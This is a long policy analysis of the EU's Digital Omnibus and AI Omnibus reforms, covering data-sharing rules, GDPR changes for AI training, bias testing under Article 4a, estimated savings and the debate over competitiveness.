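This might bring more companies into the market, which matters because the *Data Union Strategy* relies on intermediaries and shared "data spaces" for much of its data supply. But if a cloud company that trains its own AI models also ran the farm exchange, a separate subsidiary would at least have its own accounts and directors, whereas with a separate department the farms would have to trust the company's internal controls. Farmers could choose an independent service instead only if one survived the competition.

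The Council's June draft keeps the voluntary scheme and functional separation. It would exclude services used only by a closed group of companies if the group alone decides who may join. The authorities that award the label, including their top management, would have to be independent of the services they supervise. Governments could subsidise an intermediary that was legally separate from them. Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that members of Parliament presented the draft report on 13 July, which would change several parts of the Commission's proposal, and that the debate centred on simplifying data rules without weakening privacy.

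Data altruism is the official term for donating data to a cause of general interest. For example, a patients' association could collect its members' glucose readings, with their permission, and offer them to researchers. Registration would remain voluntary, but the Commission would abolish the special reporting and transparency duties and drop the planned detailed rulebook. Less paperwork would help a small association, but it would also leave donors with less information about who used their readings, so they would have to rely more on their GDPR rights.

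### Public-sector data and what large companies pay

Public bodies hold weather records, maps, company registers and court judgments, all of which are useful for training AI. Under the merged Data Act, they would apply the open-data rules whenever possible, and a separate set of rules to protected data, such as business secrets, statistical records and personal data that they can't simply publish. The law would still not force them to share protected data, but it would set conditions if they chose to. An AI company that downloaded a published court judgment would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to process the personal data in it.

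The Commission's main innovation is to let public bodies charge very large companies more and impose special licence conditions on them, particularly on "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under the Digital Markets Act. Both would have to be proportionate and based on objective criteria, such as a company's economic power and ability to obtain data. The Data Act already singles out gatekeepers in a similar way by barring them from receiving data from connected products at the user's request.

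Higher charges may not work well for open data. If a mapping agency charges a large platform €200,000 for a dataset that a start-up can download for free, the platform has a reason to get it from the start-up instead. The agency could forbid the start-up from passing the data on, but then the data would no longer be open in the usual sense, and the same restriction would stop a university from publishing a training set that contains the maps. Higher charges seem more practical for protected data, which users often access in a controlled environment run by the public body.

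Some of the most valuable data will come through projects outside the Digital Omnibus, and the developer of the tumour detector may gain more from them than from anything in the package. The Commission spent €336 million on 14 common data spaces between 2021 and 2024. The cancer-image space should hold more than 60 million images by 2027. The *Data Union Strategy* adds "data labs" that would help companies pool, label and pseudonymise data. Under the Council's rule on pseudonymised data, a developer that could not identify anyone in the resulting data might be outside the GDPR. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space, set up under a separate 2025 law, should open most types of health data to research and other secondary uses.

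### Government access in emergencies

The Data Act also lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". These include emergencies such as floods, but also some ordinary public tasks. For example, a statistical office can ask for non-personal data that it needs and cannot get in time any other way.

The Commission would limit these demands to public emergencies. After a flood, a government could still ask a mobile operator for counts of phones in each district for its response or recovery work, but it could no longer use the Data Act to request similar counts in a normal year to improve tourism statistics. The Council's April draft accepts the narrower scope but keeps a role for official statistics during emergencies, and it clarifies that small and very small companies may claim compensation.

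Companies would receive fewer demands for data, and the Commission says the change would make the rules clearer. But it would not increase the supply of data. Public bodies that want to train models for routine tasks, such as planning bus routes, would have to buy the data or find another law that entitles them to it.

### Trade secrets against data access

Data from machines can reveal how a manufacturer designs them. In exceptional circumstances, a manufacturer may currently refuse to share specific data if it can show that disclosing a trade secret would very probably cause it serious economic damage, even with confidentiality measures in place. It must notify the national authority when it refuses.

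The Commission would also let a manufacturer refuse if it showed a high risk that the secret would reach a country with weaker protection, or a company controlled by an entity from such a country. The Council's April draft includes countries whose laws look adequate but are badly enforced. The manufacturer could consider past infringements, political influence, or a duty to hand information to a foreign government. It would have to justify each refusal in writing, and it could not simply refuse everyone from a particular country. The user could challenge the refusal before the authority, a court or a dispute settlement body.

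Trade secret protection became one of the hardest issues for the governments. Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Some governments also wanted to end the automatic notification of refusals to share data, which they considered bureaucratic. In a 1 June note on the open issues, the Council of the EU's Presidency reminded governments that the Data Act rests on a "delicate balance" between protecting secrets and supplying enough good data for AI, research and innovation.

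Later that month, Czechia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that the draft had upset this balance by making the exceptions widely applicable. The Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece also preferred the earlier wording. The October mandate appears to favour the manufacturers' side, since *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* lists trade secret protection among the mandate's main aims.

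European manufacturers have trade secrets to protect, and a leak of a battery design, for example, cannot be undone. But wider exceptions will reduce the data that companies share under the Data Act, which works against the Commission's AI strategy. The notification duty is a small burden by comparison, and without it no authority would know how many requests a manufacturer refuses.

### Personal data in a connected-car dataset

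Suppose an AI developer wants to buy a year of data from 50,000 cars to predict when electric car batteries will fail. Under the Data Act, the manufacturer may sell the non-personal data only if its contract with the user, usually the car's owner or lessee, allows it. Users can also tell the manufacturer to send their cars' data to the developer, and the manufacturer may charge the developer reasonable compensation. The developer may not use the data to build a competing car.

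The Data Act doesn't provide a legal basis for processing personal data, and the GDPR prevails where the two conflict. A developer buying data therefore has to check whether it includes personal data.

| Data in the purchase | Does the GDPR apply to the developer? |
|---|---|
| Average battery temperature for each model and month | No, if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified |
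| Readings with each car's identification number | Yes, if the developer can realistically connect the number to an owner |
| A year of trips, with the identification numbers removed | Probably, because the trips themselves can identify the driver |
| Camera footage of the street | Yes, if people or number plates are recognisable |

Trip records are the easiest of these data to mistake for anonymous. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) examined 15 months of mobile phone locations for 1.5 million people, recorded hourly and only as precisely as the nearest antenna. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Singling out a trace doesn't by itself reveal whose it is, but a record of a car parked every night outside one house and every weekday at one office comes close to identifying its driver. In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club revealed that a Volkswagen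 subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible online, with precise locations for about 460,000 of them.

If the developer can separate the battery averages from the trips, it can train on the averages without the GDPR applying. If it can't, it should treat the whole dataset as personal. The Commission likewise said in its 2019 guidance on the free-flow regulation that the GDPR applies to an entire mixed dataset when its personal and other data are inextricably linked, even if the personal part is small. To predict battery failures, the developer may need charging times and outside temperatures for individual cars but not their routes, so data minimisation is a reason to leave the routes out of the purchase.

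The user who has rights under the Data Act is often not the person the data describes. A rental company, for example, may be the user of 2,000 cars and willing to share everything they record, but the data describes the customers who drove them. The manufacturer can release those customers' personal data only if it has a legal basis under the GDPR, and reading the data from the car may also require consent under the ePrivacy rules. The cars' cameras may also record pedestrians, who have no contract with either company.

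If the developer later wanted to use the trips to train a model that sets insurance prices, it would face the compatibility test. The Commission's text exempts research from this test, but pricing insurance probably wouldn't qualify as increasing society's general knowledge. If the developer had a parent company outside the EU, the manufacturer might use the new trade-secret rule to refuse to supply its battery data. That rule protects the manufacturer's designs but doesn't cover the driver's movements, so to keep her trips from leaving Europe, she would have to rely on the GDPR's rules on international transfers, which the Commission's proposal doesn't change.

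## How the GDPR changes combine with the amended AI Act

The GDPR governs what a company does with people's data, while the AI Act governs AI systems as products. It determines whether a company may sell a system, how the company must test it, and what the buyer must do when using it. Most AI developers have to follow both, so the effect of the Digital Omnibus depends partly on the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

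### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these, listed in Annex III, affect people's prospects, for example by screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late.

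Negotiators met on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch, and the website SAIG dates their agreement to 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

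The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the dates in the Council's earlier position. The high-risk duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. The text also bans AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

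The delay for Annex III systems is sixteen months, but its effects could last much longer. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts other units of the same type and model. A company that sold a hiring model to one employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same model to 500 more in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The original Act already had an exemption of this kind, but the delay extends it to new systems that enter the market during the additional sixteen months.

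### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company can't check whether its model treats disabled applicants worse without knowing which applicants are disabled. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids it to process such health data. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for such checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put them on the market. The AI Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems.

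Article 4a relies on the GDPR's existing exception for laws that serve a substantial public interest. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must be unable to detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data. The company must pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit their reuse, control and document who has access, and keep them from all other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them. For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

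The extension to deployers matters because of the ban on sharing. A supermarket chain may know which of its job applicants have declared a disability, while the developer of its screening model doesn't. The chain can't use Article 4a to send the developer that information, but it can now test the model for bias itself and tell the developer the result.

How much sensitive data a test strictly needs depends on how small a bias it has to find. If a model shortlists a share *p*₁ of applicants without a disability and *p*₂ of those with one, the number of applicants needed from each group is roughly

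*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model shortlists 20% of one group and 10% of the other, about 200 applicants from each group are enough. If the rates are 20% and 15%, about 900 from each group are needed. If one applicant in twenty has a disability, the company would have to ask about 18,000 people to find 900 who do. A regulator could reasonably accept asking that many people as strictly necessary for a large employer, but not keeping a permanent file on every applicant's health.

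Part of the bias testing can use synthetic CVs instead of applicants' health records. Glazko and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, took one real CV and made six enhanced versions by adding disability-related awards and activities. They asked GPT-4 to rank each version against the original ten times, and it put the enhanced CV first in only a quarter of the 60 trials, although that CV had everything in the original and more. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the method still works.

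However, a test of this kind finds only the biases that its designers think of. A model might mark applicants down for long gaps in employment, some of which will be due to illness. To measure how much this harms disabled applicants, a company needs to know which real applicants are disabled, and Article 4a can allow it to process that data.

The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In Joint Opinion 1/2026, issued on 20 January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" standard and clearly limiting the scope, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*. The final article requires everyone who uses it to meet the strict necessity standard and apply all the safeguards.

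The regulators had less success on scope. A separate summary on Mondaq lists the additional users the Commission proposed to cover. The final article includes all of them, though the suspected bias has to be serious. The regulators also wanted companies to remain responsible for ensuring that their staff understand AI, but the final act only requires companies to take measures to support that understanding. It is hard to know how much of the stricter wording in Article 4a is due to the opinion, because Parliament and the governments also negotiated the wording.

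Article 4a of the AI Act lets a company use sensitive data on purpose. The exception that the Digital Omnibus would add to Article 9 of the GDPR is easy to confuse with it, but would cover sensitive data that the company did not mean to collect.

| | Article 4a of the AI Act (in force) | GDPR exception in the Council mandate (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and correcting bias | None; the data are there by accident |
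| Main condition | Strictly necessary, and no other data would do | Incidental and residual |
| Access by others | Forbidden | Forbidden for data that the company cannot delete |
| Deletion | When the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | When the company finds the data, if technically possible |

A company may find that a cover letter in its training set mentions chemotherapy. Under the Council's exception, it would have to delete the remark. To keep it for a bias test, the company would have to meet every condition of Article 4a, the first of which is that the test needs real data. Some companies might be tempted to relabel leftover sensitive data as test data to avoid removing it. The records that Article 4a requires would help a regulator notice this if it asked for them.

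### Why the AI Act appears in the Council's title

The title of an EU regulation normally lists the laws it amends. The Commission's title for the Digital Omnibus leaves out the AI Act, as does the title in the Council of the EU's *Consultation of the European Central Bank by the Council* (2026), dated 11 February. The AI Act had appeared in the title by 20 February, in the Council's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026), and it is also in the title of the June draft mandate. In the Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June, officials used the longer title in the subject line and the Commission's title in the first paragraph, without explaining the difference.

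The Council has given no clear reason for adding the AI Act to the title. The titles that include it also misprint the GDPR's number as 2016/1679 instead of 2016/679, which suggests that somebody retyped the title in February and later documents copied it. The addition may be deliberate, perhaps to update cross-references once the data-sharing laws merge, or it may be a mistake, since governments were negotiating the AI Omnibus at the same time. Cornelißen doesn't include the AI Act among the laws that the October mandate would change, so the title alone is poor evidence of a substantive amendment.

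### A CV-screening model from data to deployment

A company in Toulouse wants to build a model that ranks job applications. It obtains past applications from ten large employers, trains the model on them and sells it to a supermarket chain. One of the chain's applicants has an 18-month gap in her CV from when she was being treated for cancer. The last column of the table applies only if the high-risk rules cover the model, and they may not if the company launches the model before the deadline.

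| Stage | Law today | If the Council mandate passed | AI Act from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting applications | GDPR: legal basis, compatibility with the original purpose, notices | Article 88bis would name legitimate interest; some coded data would fall outside the GDPR | Checks on the origin and suitability of the data |
| Training | GDPR: no clear exception for stray health or union details | An exception for incidental and residual details, with a duty to delete them | Relevant and sufficiently representative data |
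| Testing for bias | Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data | No change | A duty to look for bias and correct it |
| Selling the model | No high-risk requirements | No change | Documentation, conformity assessment, registration |
| Screening applicants | GDPR: impact assessment, notices, limits on automated decisions; equality law | EU-wide lists for impact assessments; a right to object on any legal basis | Human oversight, notices to applicants, logs |
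| Complaints and leaks | GDPR: access, normally within a month; breach reports within 72 hours | Easier refusal of some access requests; reports of high-risk breaches only, within 96 hours | Explanations of decisions; reports of serious incidents |

Before the company can train its commercial model on the applications, each employer has to decide whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, which was to fill vacancies. The CNIL advises French employers to delete unsuccessful applications two years after their last contact with the candidate, so an employer that offers ten years of CVs may have kept most of them unlawfully. The mandate's article on AI, Article 88bis, would not solve either problem.

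Replacing names with codes would not help much, because a quick search on a professional networking site can often identify someone from their jobs, dates and schools. The Council's rule on pseudonymised data could apply if the employers sent only broad categories, such as years of experience and type of qualification. These categories might be enough for a simple scoring model, but not for one that processes whole CVs.

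Applicants often mention a disability, a trade union post or work for a church in their cover letters. The Council's exception would help a developer whose data still contains a few such details after careful filtering. A developer that kept the letters unfiltered would struggle to argue that these details were incidental, because recruiters know to expect them.

No public authority has to approve the model before the company sells it. Even after December 2027, the developer of a hiring system will normally carry out the conformity assessment itself. But it will have to document the model's design, data, accuracy and limitations, so an authority that investigates later can examine those records.

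If a supermarket chain receives 5,000 job applications and its recruiter opens only the 200 that a model ranks highest, nobody has considered the other 4,800 applicants. They have probably received an automated decision, to which Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Regulators' guidelines from 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. An employer with 50 applications could hardly make that argument today. It would not have to under the Commission's change to Article 22, but governments removed that change from their first draft.

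The Council mandate would extend the right to object to all AI processing, so the woman could object because of her illness even if the chain's legal basis was a possible employment contract with her. The chain would then have to show compelling grounds for ranking her by software despite her objection.

From December 2027, a town hall that used the model would also have to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights. The AI Omnibus allows the town hall to reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. That would save some work, although the two documents would follow different templates, one from the Commission's AI Office and the other from the procedure the Digital Omnibus sets up.

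Some employers will ask a general chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying a specialised model. Under the AI Act, an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider. The AI Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider has clearly prohibited customers from making that change. Chatbot companies therefore have a reason to include this prohibition in their terms. A small employer that ignored it would have the duties of a provider but no right to the chatbot company's help.

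### Do the two reforms leave a gap?

noyb says the Council mandate would create "massive loopholes for AI". If that is right, applicants could get the worst of both reforms, with the AI Act's protection arriving late and the GDPR's already weakened. The standard reply is that the GDPR applies throughout. That is legally correct. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 2(7), under which the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from Article 4a and a rule on supervised test environments.

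But the GDPR mostly regulates controllers and processors, not the makers of products. If the supermarket chain runs the model on its own computers, the company in Toulouse neither decides how to use applicants' data nor processes them for the chain. If the model itself also contains no personal data, the company has almost no obligations under the GDPR after the sale. The chain must assess the risks, but it may not be able to examine how the model works. Until December 2027, the AI Act allows the company to collect health data to look for bias but does not require it to look.

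Equality law fills part of this gap. An employer may not discriminate against disabled applicants, whether a recruiter or a piece of software makes the selection. But discrimination is hard for the woman to prove. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant in Germany, the Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave the applicant no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions, but it is not much use to her yet. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so an employer can argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

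That leaves her with the GDPR's right of access, so any weakening of that right would matter more during the delay. According to Cornelißen, the mandate would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but the Council's announcement does not specify how much easier. The critics would have a strong case if an employer could treat a suspicion of discrimination as an improper motive for a request, but her position would hardly change if the employer had to prove abuse.

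Otherwise, the mandate would loosen few rules that matter to her. It would keep the current definition of personal data, and the exception for stray data concerns the training set more than her own application. The critics' argument is stronger against the Commission's proposal, because the change to Article 22 would let employers reject people automatically while the AI Act doesn't yet require human oversight.

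The GDPR changes may also enter into force only a few weeks before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply. That would happen in about November 2027 if Parliament adopted its position in February 2027 as planned, negotiations then took six months, and the formalities took 81 days, as they did between the AI Omnibus agreement and its entry into force. With slower talks, the changes would come after the duties began.

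The exemption for systems already on the market is a more lasting problem. Its reach depends largely on what counts as a significant change in a system's design, which the AI Omnibus doesn't define. A company that retrains its model every month on new job applications could argue that only the model's weights have changed, not its design. A regulator could respond that the weights determine who gets an interview. If the company's view prevailed, a supermarket could rank job applicants in 2031 with a model whose maker never had a duty under the AI Act to test it for bias. The maker would have had that duty if the employer were a town hall.

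## Expected savings, the missing impact assessment and who would benefit

The Commission expected the AI Omnibus and the Digital Omnibus together to save businesses up to €5.05 billion by 2029. About a quarter of that comes from the AI Omnibus, which is already law. The total excludes any savings from the proposed GDPR articles on AI, the definition of personal data and access requests, which the Commission did not quantify.

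### Where the €5 billion comes from

The estimates appear in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), an analysis by its officials that accompanied both proposals. The Commission told governments that all its supporting analysis was in that document, according to slides circulated by the Council of the EU. The officials assumed that the changes would apply from early 2027. Their total equals three years of recurring savings plus the one-off savings:

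3 × €1.336 billion + €1.044 billion ≈ €5.05 billion

| Change | Savings for businesses by 2029 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | €2.46 billion | 49% |
| AI Act changes | €1.29 billion | 26% |
| Lighter switching rules for custom-made cloud services | €1.02 billion | 20% |
| Other changes to the data-sharing laws | €0.16 billion | 3% |
| One portal for incident reports | €0.12 billion | 2% |
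| GDPR changes other than cookies | Not estimated | – |

These are the upper estimates. With the lower ones, the total is about €4.6 billion. Public authorities would save up to another €1 billion, nearly all of it on cookie banners.

The cookie estimate starts from a 2014 figure of about €900 per website for legal advice, privacy policies and technical work. The officials raised this to €1,200 for inflation and spread it over an assumed website life of three years, which gives €400 a year. They also assumed that the EU has 10 million active websites, that 41% of them show a banner, and that half of those would no longer need one:

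0.5 × 0.41 × 10 million × €400 = €820 million a year

The largest item in the package would therefore give about two million website owners €400 a year each.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half the banners would disappear, and the evidence for that is thin. The officials used a 2020 benchmark study to estimate that 60% of cookies would no longer need consent. But a website needs a banner if even one of its cookies requires consent. If each cookie had an independent 60% chance of being exempt, only about 8% of sites with five cookies could drop the banner (0.6⁵). Real websites are less random, since many small ones only count their visitors, and 40% of the small firms in a Commission survey mainly used cookies for statistics. Removing half the banners is therefore possible, but if only a quarter disappeared, the total for 2029 would fall by €1.2 billion.

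The officials also valued the time people spend clicking on banners at €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion a year, and sensibly kept it out of the business total. The upper figure looks like a mistake, because it should be 70% of €11.2 billion, which is €7.8 billion. They expected browser signals to save users about €500 million a year, but governments have since dropped the signals.

The timetable has also slipped. The Council mandate would give countries 24 months to write the new cookie rules into national law. If the regulation entered into force in November 2027, that deadline would fall in November 2029, and most of the €2.46 billion would probably arrive after the period the Commission counted.

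Two changes account for nearly all the AI Act savings. Companies would save €223 million a year by no longer having to ensure that their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million a year because the high-risk rules would start only when technical standards were ready. The adopted law kept a weaker training duty, so companies will save less than the full €223 million. A sixteen-month delay alone can't save companies money for three years, so the officials' total makes sense only if the standards make compliance permanently cheaper.

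The officials said exact savings from the GDPR changes are impossible to calculate because costs differ by company size and sector, and the law's effects are hard to separate from those of new technology and other regulation. That is a fair reason not to give one figure for the whole reform, but savings from some parts can be estimated. The officials cite a survey that found an average of 363 breach reports a day between January 2024 and January 2025, or about 132,000 a year. If nine in ten of those reports fell below the new threshold and each had taken one working day, at the €33.50 an hour that the officials use for cookies, companies would save about €32 million a year, roughly 4% of the cookie figure.

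Any large benefit to companies from the GDPR changes would probably come far more from wider use of personal data than from reduced paperwork. The changes that allow wider use are also the most likely to affect the people whose data companies use.

### Why there was no full impact assessment

An impact assessment compares several ways of solving a problem, including leaving the law unchanged, and estimates who would gain and lose under each. The Commission's rules normally require one for proposals with significant effects, and a separate scrutiny board checks the result. The Commission did not carry one out for these amendments, arguing that they were targeted and technical, and "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The quotation comes from *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critical paper by the Jacques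 Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

That argument may hold for a common breach-report template, but it is hard to accept for the main GDPR articles, because legislators have found other options for them. Governments went through several versions of the rule on pseudonymised data within a year, and Parliament's two rapporteurs have tabled rival definitions of scientific research.

The Jacques Delors Centre also objects that the officials counted savings and almost no costs. For example, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that they themselves consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It expected this to save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total. It did not ask how much harder it would be for authorities to find systems that companies had wrongly classified. The Commission's own handbook for such estimates tells officials to consider indirect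 costs and lost benefits, because cutting costs can otherwise make a law less effective.

Civil society groups complained about the procedure before the Commission published its proposal. noyb's *Open letter* (2025), written with EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objected that a leaked draft changed core parts of the GDPR although the Commission had announced targeted adjustments. A coalition of 127 organisations, including trade unions, then sent a second letter. The Commission has not changed its position. In November, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, still insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

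Governments have been selective in raising the missing impact assessment. They raised it when they discussed browser signals, but the staff document doesn't support their own Article 25a either, because they wrote that article months after the document.

The omission could matter in court. EU law must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice has held that legislators need enough information to judge proportionality, though not always a formal impact assessment. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that lorries must return to their home base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show they had enough information about its effects. In *Schecke*, a 2010 case about publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, it struck down the rules partly because the institutions had not considered less intrusive ways of publishing the information. A challenge to the Commission's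 definition of personal data could draw on both judgments. Article 88bis would be harder to challenge on this ground if it only confirms existing law.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has criticised the Commission for skipping impact assessments on proposals other than the Digital Omnibus. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), dated 23 June, covers proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. She found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. For the sustainability proposal, the Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Commission's rules allow exceptions for urgent proposals but do not define urgency, so in her view almost anything could qualify if the Commission's leadership wanted it to.

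Her findings don't apply directly to the Digital Omnibus. The Commission based its decision here on the technical nature of the changes, whereas those cases were about urgency. It also published the staff document on the same day as the proposal, and it had invited comments beforehand and received 513 responses. But Anjinho doubted that such an early call for comments is enough, because people should also be able to respond to worked-out options. In April 2026 the Commission announced a category of "targeted initiatives", which optimise a law without significantly altering its objectives and may be subject to different requirements. It could describe the Digital Omnibus that way. The European Ombudsman declined to judge the new category until its details are clear.

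Parliament could still order its own assessment, as it did for the migrant-smuggling proposals. That would take time, and the reform's strongest supporters have the least reason to ask for it. The Commission is also carrying out a "digital fitness check" on the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws. It plans to adopt the results in the first quarter of 2027, which may be too late to influence Parliament's position, due to be settled at about the same time.

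### What Parliament's own study found

Parliament's consumer protection committee commissioned a study, PE 772.641, which Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė completed in February 2026. They judged the GDPR amendments to be the most far-reaching part of the package. In their view, the Commission pursues competitiveness mainly by loosening procedures and definitions. They advised Parliament to separate changes that remove duplication, such as common reporting templates, from those that alter safeguards, such as changes to the GDPR's scope and the rules on AI training. They wanted a clearer justification for each major amendment, including the savings for each type of organisation and who would gain and lose. They also suggested trying guidance and templates before reopening the law.

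The study draws on published reactions, interviews with legal and policy experts, and the text of the two proposals. This method is good for finding disagreements and unclear drafting, but it can't measure how much the reform would change investment or AI development. The study also predates the Council mandate and Parliament's draft report. Its call for better evidence is therefore more useful than any forecast based on it.

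### Has the GDPR held European companies back?

Industry groups and supporters of the reform such as Aura Salla argue that Europe can't build leading AI companies without freer use of data. Economists haven't tested that claim directly, but they have studied what happened to companies when the GDPR took effect in 2018.

The most relevant study is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues. It uses records from a large cloud provider to compare EU companies with similar US ones before and after the GDPR began to apply. The EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without the GDPR. The researchers estimated that it had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness inspired much of the Commission's simplification programme,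 has quoted the 20% figure.

The GDPR may have reduced venture investment too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) also used US companies for comparison, and found that in the months after the GDPR took effect, EU technology start-ups had about 18% fewer funding deals a week and raised about 40% less in an average deal. This was a short period, however, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

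*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported the largest effects. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by half. Because the store is global, the study had no comparable group of apps unaffected by the law, so other changes in the store could account for part of the drop.

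There is less evidence about AI companies. Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*. Those with customers in Europe were more likely to have created a position to handle GDPR issues and to have moved resources to compliance. The survey shows that the law imposed compliance costs on them, but not that it led them to build fewer or worse products.

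These studies are strong evidence that the GDPR reduced companies' use of data, but some reduction was the purpose of the law. A company that deletes ten years of customer records it never needed will appear in the cloud study as a loss, although its customers are safer. The European Commission cites an estimate by the French regulator that the GDPR prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses by encouraging better cybersecurity. It also cites a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 96% of respondents said the benefits of privacy spending outweighed the costs. That survey is weak evidence because the respondents were security and privacy professionals, whose jobs depend on that spending.

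These results are also hard to apply to the Digital Omnibus. The researchers measured the effects of introducing an entire law, mostly before 2020 and before companies trained large language models on much of the web. Changing a few articles would not reverse the whole effect, particularly for companies that have already paid for their compliance systems. If the GDPR raised the cost of data by 20%, nobody knows whether Article 88c would remove one percentage point of that or ten.

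The Commission's descriptions of Article 88c are hard to reconcile. In the staff document, officials predicted that the GDPR changes on AI and legitimate interest would "significantly bolster AI innovation for all entrepreneurs". Less than two weeks later, the Commission told governments in a slide presentation that the article creates no new ground for processing and reflects the regulators' existing opinion. Both could be true only if legal uncertainty is a major obstacle to innovation. The venture capital study offers some support for this, because investors reacted before regulators had fined many companies. But Article 88c leaves the balancing test in place, so it would remove only some of the uncertainty.

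### Large platforms or European start-ups?

noyb's reply to the competitiveness argument is that the largest US platforms already hold the data and would gain most. Its founder, Max Schrems, accuses the Commission of favouring large technology companies, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposal sparks alarm over weakened privacy rules*. The Jacques Delors Centre makes a similar economic point. Where foreign companies already dominate a market, looser rules for everyone may strengthen them further. Under the same permission to train on user data, a social network with hundreds of millions of European users has far more to train on than a start-up in Lyon.

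How much the platforms would gain depends on what Article 88bis means. Meta already trains on Europeans' public posts under the present law, and the court in Cologne declined to stop it. If the article merely confirms that law, Meta gains little beyond a lower risk of losing a future case. If noyb is right that AI interests would automatically prevail, the platforms could use material that no start-up can scrape or buy, including years of private conversations. noyb's economic argument therefore depends on a doubtful reading of the legal text.

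Lower legal risk could be worth more money to a large company but a larger share of turnover to a small one. Meta's turnover in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6.6 billion. If the article removed a 5% chance of that fine, it would be worth about $330 million to Meta, or 0.2% of its turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is €20 million, so the same reduction in risk would be worth €1 million, or 10% of its turnover. The difference is smaller in practice because regulators would rarely fine a start-up anything close to the maximum. Even so, legal certainty probably matters more to a small company that can't afford a long court case.

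Evidence from online advertising supports this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, and the market became 17% more concentrated because websites tended to drop the smaller ones. The number they used had recovered by the end of 2018. A strict law can therefore help Google, at least for a while, if customers think a large supplier is safer. For the same reason, a bank might choose a well-known chatbot over one from a new company.

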